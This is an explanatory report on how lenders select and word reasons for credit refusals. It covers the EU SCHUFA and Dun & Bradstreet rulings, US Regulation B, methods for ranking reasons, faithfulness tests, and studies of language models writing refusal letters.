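The legal pressure on SCHUFA came largely from a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA argued that it supplied a score and its business partner made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if a company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to sign a contract.

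Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Huertas lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards must include the person's right to human review, to give her own view and to contest the result. The GDPR's general duty to explain automated decisions then applies to the bureau as well as the lender.

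The ruling left open how heavily a company must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A consumer cannot see how a bank uses her score, so she cannot know which rights she has against SCHUFA. The regional court in Bamberg later found, in one consumer's case, that SCHUFA's score largely guides what banks and other companies do. vzbv notes that other consumers can't be sure the same applies to them without going to court. It wanted the law to presume heavy reliance unless the company shows otherwise.

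Whether the ruling caused the new score is less certain. Blasek (2025) reports, in slides for a German conference, that SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the judgment. Huertas notes that SCHUFA calls the reforms voluntary, while commentators think the court had made them practically unavoidable. SCHUFA may well have started the reforms voluntarily and then had little choice but to finish them after the ruling.

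Germany has also changed its own law. The Bundestag passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026, a month after SCHUFA introduced its score. Parliament had first debated an earlier version in May 2024, but that bill lapsed when the governing coalition broke up. According to vzbv, the new section applies from November 2026.

The 2024 bill would have barred bureaus from scoring minors and from using several kinds of data:

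- sensitive data, such as information on health or religion
- people's names
- data from their use of social networks
- information about payments into and out of their bank accounts
- address data

The consumer federation urged the new government to keep these exclusions. It argued that if a person's score depends on her address, she may get a bad score because her neighbours pay late.

That argument is about where people live, but SCHUFA's criterion measures how long they have lived at their address. A ban on address data might therefore not cover it, depending on how courts and data protection authorities interpret the ban. vzbv had asked for a broader rule excluding any information not directly connected to a person's payment behavior, and gave frequent moves as an example. In June 2026, two months after the Bundestag passed section 37a, vzbv still listed the unfair use of such information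 among the questions lawmakers needed to settle, along with whether the new rules cover every credit score that companies buy from outside providers.

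## Selecting the true reasons for one decision

SCHUFA's published rules let people see all twelve criteria and the points for each. An American who is denied credit usually receives a letter with a few reasons and no points, so the lender has to choose which reasons to list. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits that choice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and its official commentary.

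### What Regulation B requires

The duty to give reasons dates from Congress's 1976 amendments to the Act. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their applications or correct errors.

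The main provision, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must write to the applicant and either give its reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. "Low credit", one of the reasons in X-Net, would therefore be inadequate if it meant only a low score.

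The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one that the applicant cannot connect to repaying a loan, such as the age of her car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

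The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess the direction in that case, but it is harder to guess for other features. Suppose an American lender gave points for having a property loan, as SCHUFA does, and refused a woman who had paid off her mortgage. If the lender gave "property loans" as the reason, she would probably conclude that she had borrowed too much.

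Regulation B clearly imposes only one of the four demands on a reason, that it be faithful to the decision. Specific reasons are easier to understand than vague ones, but the lender does not have to check whether applicants understand them, consider them fair or can act on them.

Many lenders decide in several steps, and the commentary requires the reasons to come from the step that the applicant failed. The car buyer passed the affordability test and failed the scorecard, so her lender could not lawfully give her income as a reason. If an applicant passes the scorecard but an employee refuses her after reading her file, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If her score falls between a clear pass and a clear fail and an employee refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender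 must name that fact.

The same letter may also list both the principal reasons for the decision and the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if inquiries are among them. This list does not replace the principal reasons. For example, a lender might refuse someone mainly because of her income and also have to tell her that heavy card use lowered her credit score. She could easily mistake her card use for the main reason she was refused.

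### Form C-1 and the reasons in X-Net

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters that lenders may use. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 reasons, with a space for others. The table lists these 23 reasons in shortened form, next to the reasons named in the X-Net publications.

| Subject | Reasons on form C-1 | Reasons in X-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Credit record (12) | No credit file; limited credit experience; late payments to this lender or to others; debt collection or court judgment; garnishment; foreclosure or repossession; bankruptcy; recent inquiries; too few, unsuitable or unverifiable credit references | No credit; limited credit; low credit; limited credit history |
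| Job (3) | Irregular employment; length of employment; employment not verifiable | No job; unstable job; no, limited or unstable job history |
| Income (2) | Too low for the amount requested; not verifiable | No, low or unstable income |
| Debt (1) | Excessive obligations compared with income | Current debt; loan history |
| Home (3) | Length of residence; temporary residence; residence not verifiable | None named |
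| Other (2) | Incomplete application; insufficient collateral | Incomplete application; lack of collateral; failed background check |

The two lists are very similar. Credit is the largest group on the form and was the most frequent reason in X-Net. Two of the rarer answers in X-Net, incomplete application and lack of collateral, also have counterparts on the form.

Participants may therefore have been repeating what lenders write in refusal letters. Regulation B already contained sample letters in 2011, when the Federal Reserve Board, then responsible for the regulation, added credit scores to them. That was eight years before the Fujitsu surveys came out. Someone who had received such a letter, or heard a relative complain about one, could repeat its reasons when asked why a bank might refuse a loan.

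But the lists could also be similar because both describe how banks lend. The forms include factors that lenders commonly consider, and people can know that banks care about income without having read a refusal letter. Fujitsu's annotators may also have made the lists more similar, since they chose labels such as "unstable job" and "limited credit history" after the participants had written their answers.

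The differences between the lists are more informative than the matches. Three of the form's reasons concern the applicant's home and three concern credit references, yet none of the published X-Net reasons mentions either. Participants who were repeating refusal letters would probably have given a few of these. This suggests that most participants drew on a general idea of what banks want, which the letters may have helped to shape. However, the full list of 60 reasons is unpublished and may include some about housing.

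A new survey that recorded who had read a refusal letter could show whether people learn their reasons from these letters. The answer would affect how lenders should use X-Net. If people do learn from letters, a reason that sounds strange today, such as the share of card limits in use, could become familiar once enough lenders explain it.

Lenders can also misuse the checklist by ticking the closest reason on the form when it is not the one they used, which the appendix prohibits. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

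### Two ways to rank the reasons on a scorecard

The CFPB also provides a sample letter for scorecards, form C-3, which gives the reasons the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants". The form doesn't specify which other applicants, and the choice of comparison group can change the reasons.

The official commentary gives two example methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the principal reasons are the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

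In an invented example, a lender refuses credit to a man who scored 57 on its scorecard, below the pass mark of 95. Unlike the car buyer's lender, this one includes income in its scorecard.

| Feature | His points | Average of people who barely passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 10 | 22 | −12 | 30 | −20 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 | 20 | −8 | 21 | −9 |
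| Recent inquiries | 15 | 21 | −6 | 22 | −7 |
| Income | 20 | 34 | −14 | 33 | −13 |
| Total | 57 | 97 | −40 | 106 | −49 |

His main problem is his income when he is compared with people who barely passed, but it is his card use when he is compared with all applicants. The ranking changes even though his finances and the scorecard stay the same. This is because people who barely pass also tend to use a lot of their card limits, so his heavy use stands out less among them, while their income points are about the same as everyone else's.

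If the lender gives the man only one reason for his refusal, the method determines which one. With two reasons, he learns about income and card use under either method, though in a different order. With four, he learns about everything in the scorecard. Real models often have far more than four features, so the method can determine which facts the letter includes.

Both rankings are true, because each describes a real difference between this man and a group of applicants. Comparing him with people who barely passed seems more useful, because their scores show what was enough for approval, while the average applicant may have scored far above the pass mark. The commentary accepts both methods, as well as any other that produces substantially similar results.

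The lender must also decide what counts as one reason. If it combines card use and recent inquiries as "demand for credit", the man is 18 points short on that reason compared with people who barely passed, which puts it ahead of income, where he is 14 points short. Combining account age with inquiries instead gives a shortfall of 14 points, which ties with income. Combining all three bureau features as "credit record" gives 26.

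Combining features always makes a shared weakness look larger than treating them separately does, but it can be justified. The HELOC dataset, for example, spreads late payments over several features. A borrower with a bad payment record might lose a few points on each, and none of them might appear in the list of reasons, even though late payments were the main reason for the refusal.

But broad headings can hide facts an applicant needs. Under Appendix C, a lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately, and the same reasoning would apply to card use and inquiries. A sensible compromise would be to combine features for the ranking but name them individually in the letter, for instance "the share of your card limits in use and the number of recent credit inquiries".

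A lender should decide how it will select reasons before it sees the results. If it tried several methods on each refusal and used the one that gave the least embarrassing reasons, its letters would mislead applicants even if every reason in them were true.

### Selecting reasons from complex models

For a model without points, lenders can use a method such as SHAP to calculate each variable's contribution, then rank the contributions. The developer chooses the comparison group by supplying background data to the software. For a model that only adds points, SHAP reproduces the table above. If the background data cover all applicants, the man's card use contributes −20 and his income −13. If they cover only people who barely passed, the contributions are −12 and −14, so income ranks above card use. A developer can therefore change the reasons in thousands of letters by replacing the background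 data, without changing the model.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. The bank later applied for a patent on it, which does not show that it uses the method for its own letters. The method has four steps:

1. Combine related features into factors that an applicant can be told about. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
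2. Choose a reference profile, which is a set of values that the model would approve.
3. Start with the reference profile and replace its factors one by one with the applicant's values, noting how much each replacement raises the predicted risk. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors, and average the results for each factor.
4. Give the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

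The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated this with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. They also discussed other references, including the profile closest to the applicant's own that would just have passed. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the pass mark, because the letter should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and because she needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. This is good advice, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the law, because the commentary they cite accepts a comparison with all applicants as well as with people who barely passed.

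Interactions between features raise a problem that a simple scorecard does not have. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which risk is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. A short credit history and high card use add 4 to the applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other features are.

| Factor | Contribution under the Wells Fargo method | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
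|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Credit history and card use get 2 each because the method averages over all orders of the factors. Card use gets 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after credit history, and 0 in the rest. A letter with two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, even though improving card use alone would lower the risk by 4, more than improving either of the named factors. If the bureau had recorded the applicant's card balance incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

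Ranking factors by how much improving each one alone would help can miss factors that counted against the applicant. Suppose the model adds a penalty for having either a short history or high card use, and the applicant has both. Improving only one would leave the penalty in place, so both factors would be ranked at zero and the letter would mention neither. The Wells Fargo method would divide the penalty between them.

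Combining history and card use into one factor would help in the original example, because the combined factor would get the full 4 and rank first. But the developer would have to know about the interaction in advance, and a different pair of features may interact for the next applicant.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have developed many tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model, but these may not settle such questions because they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three of the tests.

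Two of the three apply easily to the example above. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls when the tester removes the named factors, which here means replacing them with the reference values. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the tester keeps only the named factors and replaces the rest. The table compares two possible letters to the applicant, whose risk is 9.5 above that of the reference profile.

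| Factors named in the letter | Fall in risk when they are removed | Risk that remains when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and high card use | 7 | 3 |

The letter that mentions card use scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing high card use also removes the effect of the short history. The letter that mentions inquiries scores better on sufficiency, because high card use has no effect without a short history. The third test, infidelity, measures how well numerical contributions predict the changes in the model's output when the tester alters the applicant's features in many ways.

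According to Shanklin and colleagues, these disagreements arise because each test checks a different claim, not because of measurement errors. An explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and a list of reasons doesn't show which claim is meant. For example, "late payments and high card use" could mean that the refusal depended on these facts, or that they would have been enough for it.

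Shanklin and colleagues therefore rewrite eight tests in a common form to show what each one assumes. Each test requires choosing which changes to the applicant's data to consider, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They propose that an auditor justify these choices by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. For adverse action notices, this approach supports using a reference near the pass mark but does not settle how to treat interactions between variables. An applicant who wants to correct errors or improve her position needs to know which facts would make the most difference. This is a reason against dividing the effect of an interaction among the variables involved, though Shanklin and colleagues offer no alternative rule.

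Under their argument, whether a stated reason is faithful to the model is still a question of fact. A letter that gives income as a reason for denial is false if the model ignores income. The tests differ in which of the true reasons they identify as the principal ones.

The paper is theoretical and does not show how often these choices would change a real letter. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending* (2023), the American research organisation FinRegLab tested tools for producing adverse action notices. Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab judged the reasons by different criteria. A tool that did well by those criteria could still do badly by others, so a lender that buys one should ask what the test measured.

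To find out how often the selection method changes the reasons given, a lender could take a few thousand past refusals by its own model, select the reasons using two reference profiles and two ways of grouping the variables, and count how many letters would differ. If 2% differ, the choice of method hardly matters, but if 40% do, the lender needs a better justification for its choice than that it was the software's default setting.

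### The law after the withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on refusals by complex models. The first, from 2022, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use algorithms they do not fully understand. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of reasons on the sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, the lender probably could not tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if it regarded the profession as a sign of her future income. A lender that cut a customer's card limit because of where he shopped would probably have to mention the type of shop, since "purchasing history" was too vague.

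The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency decided not to enforce while it reviewed them. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

The withdrawal did not change lenders' basic duties. The 2023 circular stated that such circulars impose no legal requirements on companies. The regulation and its commentary require specific reasons and accurate descriptions, and they prohibit ticking the closest reason. None of these provisions exempts complex models, so a lender still cannot lawfully send an applicant a guess when it cannot find out why its model refused her.

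The CFPB has withdrawn its published view of how these general rules apply to new kinds of data. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and a court might agree. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits for consumers.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes. The agency removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that lenders must still send notices and still may not treat applicants differently because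 of characteristics such as race or sex. A lender that refused someone because of her sex would have to say so in the notice or lie, so truthful notices can help to expose such treatment.

Some states are adding their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This would help the applicant whose card balance was wrong, because she would see the balance even if the letter did not mention card use. But a list of data would not show her which items mattered, so she would still need the principal reasons.

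### Explanations under EU law

European law gives applicants a right to a fuller explanation, though usually only if they ask for one. The leading judgment is case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

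The court held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

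An American lender may give "income" as a reason without explaining how it affected the result, but a European lender to which the judgment applies has to explain this. In the scorecard example, the European lender could tell the man that he was 38 points short, and that he would have had 14 more with the income points of a typical applicant who barely passed. He would then know that his income alone did not cause the refusal, which he could not learn from an American letter that ranked income first.

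The two systems also differ on the role of credit bureaus. In the CFPB's sample letters, the lender tells the applicant that the bureau "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply the reasons. Under the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a European bureau may have to explain its score itself.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds duties for lenders from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, other than mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant, she can ask for a person to intervene. She is then entitled to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can give her own view and request a review. This right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, such as when an employee approves the computer's result.

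A lender that refuses an application must inform the consumer without delay and, if it used automated processing, say so. If it based the refusal on a database search, it must also give the result and name the database. The directive does not require the lender to list its principal reasons at that point, and many consumers may never ask for them.

The directive also affects which reasons can be true. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use data from social networks. European lenders therefore cannot rely on a bureau score alone if the bureau, like SCHUFA, has no income data. This should make "your income is too low" a true reason more often, although a lender may still check income in a separate step, as the car buyer's lender did. Neither the directive nor the judgment in C-203/22 gives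 a method for choosing among several true reasons, so European lenders must choose a comparison group and a way of grouping features without examples like the two that the CFPB gives.

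## Putting the reasons into words applicants understand

Once a lender has selected the factors behind a refusal, it has to name them in the letter. A feature name like "NetFractionRevolvingBurden" would mean nothing to the car buyer. The lender can write a phrase for each feature in advance, train a model on explanations that people have supplied, or have a language model write the text. Any of these methods can produce a false reason even when the lender has selected the right factor.

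### A dictionary of phrases

The simplest method is a dictionary with one phrase for each feature. The lender looks up the selected features and copies the phrases into the letter. A lawyer can check every phrase before any applicant sees it. These entries for three HELOC features seem reasonable at first:

| Feature | Phrase | What the phrase leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NetFractionRevolvingBurden | You are using a large share of your card limits | Whether the balance rose or the limit fell |
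| AverageMInFile | Your credit history is short | The feature is the average age of all accounts |
| PercentTradesNeverDelq | You have paid late on too many accounts | The feature is a percentage of all accounts |

The second phrase can be false. A woman who got her first card 20 years ago and opened five accounts this month has accounts that are 40 months old on average. Her history is long, but most of her accounts are new. The third phrase has a similar problem. Someone who once paid late on one of five accounts has a value of 80%, which is worse than the 88% for someone who has paid late on three of 25.

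The first phrase is true but may mislead. If a bank halves the $5,000 limit of a customer who owes $2,000, her card use rises from 40% to 80% although she has borrowed nothing more. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats balance, limit and card use as one block, because the first two determine the third. A lender could likewise look at all three before choosing a phrase.

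A fixed phrase is also accurate only if the feature always works in the same direction. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov made the effect of a credit file's age depend on card use, so the same age could help one applicant and hurt another. A lender using such a model would sometimes tell people "your credit history is short" when their long history had counted against them. The dictionary would need a separate phrase for each direction, or the lender would have to rule out such effects when building the model.

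Phrases that make sense separately can also be confusing together. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* gives the example of a consumer whose credit score notice lists her low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five open accounts as a risk. She could satisfy both by opening accounts and hardly using them, but she might well conclude that she should borrow more.

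### Learning from explanations that people supply

*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* describes a method called TED that starts with explanations written by people, whereas a dictionary starts with the model's features. Each training example contains an applicant's features, a decision and the reason for it. TED joins the decision and the reason into a single label, such as "refuse: high debt", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict it. The classifier then produces a decision and a reason together for each new applicant.

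Hind, Wei and Zhang had no credit data with explanations from real loan officers, so they used an algorithm to learn approval rules from HELOC. They rounded its thresholds to make the rules more like a person's, for instance from 52 months to 48. An applicant passes if she meets either of these rules:

- She uses at most 60% of her card limits, has never paid late on more than 85% of her accounts, has accounts more than four years old on average, and has not paid late in the past 12 months.
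- She uses at most 40% of her card limits and has had no credit inquiry in the past two years.

The rules correctly predicted repayment for 71% of the people in the data. The researchers used these rules to generate an artificial decision and explanation for each person. Card use above 60% became "high debt", which was enough for a refusal. Card use between 40% and 60% became "medium debt", which the explanation combined with one other failing, such as a recent late payment. If an applicant had several other failings, the explanation gave only the first in a fixed order.

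A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reproduced almost all the decisions and explanations, even when the researchers increased the number of possible explanations from nine to more than 30. Two other classifiers became unstable, and in some settings they got only about half the explanations right. Removing the explanations from 90% of the training examples reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers also added random variation to imitate loan officers who disagree about what counts as high debt. Accuracy fell gradually, and the best classifiers stayed close to the highest accuracy possible.

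These results show that a classifier can recover simple rules from examples those rules produced, but not that it could learn from real loan officers, who may not apply any consistent rules.

TED also cannot check whether the supplied reasons are true. If loan officers refuse people from certain neighbourhoods and write "high debt" in the file, the classifier will learn to refuse those people and give the same reason. Many credit models are also trained on repayment records rather than officers' decisions. Hind, Wei and Zhang acknowledge that it is hard to explain from a past borrower's application why she defaulted, so a lender using these records would struggle to collect explanations.

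### The generator trained on X-Net

Srinivasan and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on the sentences from the Fujitsu surveys. In such a system, one network learns to produce output that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples. Their system takes a reason at two levels, such as "credit" and "low credit", and produces a sentence.

Text generators of this kind normally needed far more than X-Net's 2,432 sentences, so the team made several changes to an existing design. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. The table shows how successive versions expressed "low credit".

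| Version | Perplexity | Reason in the generated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 10.4 | "the applicant is not enough the income" |
| More flexible random input | 7.3 | "the applicant's income is too low" |
| Broad reason added | 6.4 | "the applicant has a poor credit history" |
| Specific reason added | 6.1 | "the applicant's credit score is low" |

In the second version, perplexity was almost a third lower and the sentence was in good English, but the reason in it was still income, which was wrong. Adding two more components to classify the sentences by reason left perplexity almost unchanged, at 6.15.

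The team also trained the network on X-Net's sentence pairs, one sentence to educate the applicant and one to advise her, so that it learned to turn one kind into the other. In one pair, the first sentence is a statement that there are outstanding loan payments, and the second is a request to complete them before applying again. Given a sentence about inconsistent loan payments, the best version generated advice to keep paying on time. A version trained without matched pairs generated a suggestion to ask for an amount better suited to the applicant's income, which was unrelated to the problem.

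The generator was never connected to a credit model. Srinivasan and colleagues thought it could be combined with existing explanation methods, but they did not try, because people's reasons seldom appeared as features in the datasets. Someone therefore has to supply the reason for a refusal, and the generator would write an equally fluent sentence for a reason that played no part in it. A lender that already knows the reason has little need for a generator, since X-Net has about 60 specific reasons and an employee could write a sentence of each kind for all of them in a few days.

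### Language models that write the letter

Large language models can now write fluent letters without any training on loan refusals. The lender gives the model a table of feature attributions and asks it to explain them to the applicant. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, German Credit and three others on employees, school pupils and law students. Each prompt contained the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values.

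The researchers checked whether the text gave each feature's correct value, correctly said whether the feature had helped or hurt the person, and put the features in the right order of importance.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct rank | Correct direction, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
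| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

The larger models did much better, and newer ones would probably do better still. But a lender that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and small models often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong. In 86% of the errors about direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the attributions.

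Many of the errors on German Credit concerned three values that sound bad but had lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. The dataset's faulty dictionary may explain these errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite the 1994 version, but in the corrected version the same codes appear to stand for a healthy account balance, large savings and a record of repaying every loan at the bank. The language models still misrepresented the information they received, but part of that information was probably wrong, so even a faithful translation could give an applicant a false reason.

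#### Differences between social groups

Errors like these can affect some groups more than others even if the language model doesn't use group membership. In the employee data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because it treated more experience as better. Women were twice as likely as men to have this much experience. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

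Other differences arose because the prompt mentioned the person's group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no role in the decision. This statement took up part of the 250-word limit. When the prompt mentioned race, the texts for non-white applicants covered about half as many additional features as when it did not. The tone could also change, as when GPT-4o mini wrote more negatively about older credit applicants if the prompt gave their age as 25.

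The two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups when the prompts left out characteristics such as sex, age and race. A lender should therefore leave out these characteristics and also use a faithful model, since neither measure is enough alone. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

#### Why the language model needs the attributions

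In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rank the features behind predictions on Lending Club loans. When the prompt included the correct ranking, the models copied it almost perfectly. The only mistake across 3,000 answers was a changed feature name, "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years".

The researchers then removed the ranking and asked the language models, which still had the applicant's data and the predicted risk, to name the four most important features. For a model made of decision trees, they got an average of 0.4 to 0.9 features right out of four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 0.7 right. Giving the language models two worked examples raised the best average to 1.5.

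The language models failed mainly because they could not see the credit model, so they could only guess from what usually matters in lending. A better language model would guess better about lending in general but still couldn't know what a particular credit model had done. The success at copying is also limited, because the answers were lists rather than letters. A letter also has to state the direction of each effect and connect the facts, which is where the models in the other study made mistakes.

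#### Checking the text before sending it

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, show how badly a small language model can explain a credit decision even when it receives the attributions. In one example, a 34-year-old applicant who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. Microsoft's phi-2, the language model, left out the loan size and gave the applicant's age, income and business plans as the reasons, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered the predicted risk.

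This is a single case with a small, old language model, so we can't tell from it how often such failures occur. The researchers partly blame the attributions, because income pushed the predicted risk in the same direction for only 53% of the applicants they examined. But a split near half is expected if low incomes raise the predicted risk and high incomes lower it, so that figure is not worrying in itself.

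Their proposed checks are more useful. A program should confirm three things before the lender sends the text:

1. Every feature in the text was among those supplied.
2. The text gives the right direction for each.
3. The text names the most important feature.

If any check fails, the lender sends a standard text instead, so it still needs a dictionary.

A lender could also have the language model correct its own text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), by Yifan He and David Martens, describes a system in which a second language model extracts the ranks, directions and values from a draft. The system compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back to the first model. Such checks depend on correct extraction. Van den Bulck and colleagues also used a language model for this step, and when they checked 100 of its extractions by hand, 94 were completely right.

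Even perfect extraction would not catch an invented explanation of why a feature matters. GPT-4o mini, for instance, wrote that greater work experience "correlates with stability and commitment", but a table of attributions contains nothing about commitment. The safest prompt would ask the model only for what counted against the applicant and forbid it from explaining why, unless the lender has written and checked the explanation.

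### When a familiar reason replaces the true one

All these methods can replace the reason that drove the decision with one that people readily accept. Lenders have some justification for simplifying, since applicants don't need to know that a model uses the average age of accounts in months, and any wording leaves something out. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without technical training preferred written explanations to raw SHAP output and understood them better.

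But an applicant who gets a familiar reason is unlikely to question it. "Your income is too low" will produce fewer complaints than "you opened your first account 19 months ago", so a lender that counts complaints could conclude that the false reason works better. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an innocuous reason could hide a refusal based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It could also hide an error in the applicant's file.

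These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a lender can simplify the words without changing the facts. One usable rule allows a broader phrase only if it covers the features that mattered and doesn't suggest a false cause. The table applies the rule to the car buyer, who lost points for using 82% of her card limits and for having a short credit history.

| Phrase | Covers what mattered? | Suggests a false cause? | Allowed? |
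|---|---|---|---|
| Your debts are too high for your income | No | Yes, she passed the affordability test | No |
| You have a poor credit record | Yes | Yes, it suggests missed payments, and she has none | No |
| You are new to credit | Only the short history | No | Only with a second reason |
| You are using most of your card limits, and you opened your first account recently | Yes | No | Yes |

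"Information in your credit report" would also pass, since it covers both features and suggests nothing false. But it is useless to the applicant and too vague for the US rules. Lenders should therefore choose the narrowest phrase that applicants will understand.

A broader phrase such as "late payments" is most helpful when several features measure the same thing. The lender should then group those features before ranking the reasons, rather than choose the broad phrase afterwards. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a Wells Fargo method that groups features in this way.

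Lenders can use past applications to test whether a phrase suggests a false cause. Suppose a lender wants to write "high debt" when an applicant uses more than 60% of their card limit. It can count how many past applicants above that level owed less than the average applicant. If one in three did, the phrase would mislead many people, and the lender should write about card limits instead.

Sometimes a feature obscures the facts behind it. The data that Pratama and Tseng used include a grade from A to G that the lender had given each loan. A previous default was one of the strongest signs of risk in their simplest model, a logistic regression, but ranked 16th of 17 inputs in their most accurate model. The researchers attribute the low ranking to the grade already reflecting the default. A letter based on the more accurate model would mention the grade and not the default, which would be faithful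 to the model but tell the applicant almost nothing. The lender should find out what lowered her grade and report that, without assuming that a default was responsible.

### Building the model from understandable features

A lender can avoid much of this translation by choosing features that applicants already understand. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* partly does this by sorting HELOC's 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and the age of accounts. A small scorecard for each group produces a risk estimate, and its model combines the ten estimates with a weighted sum.

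The model was at least as accurate as the more complex ones its designers tried. The table shows a selection. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and "ranges" means the designers first divided each feature into ranges, as in a scorecard.

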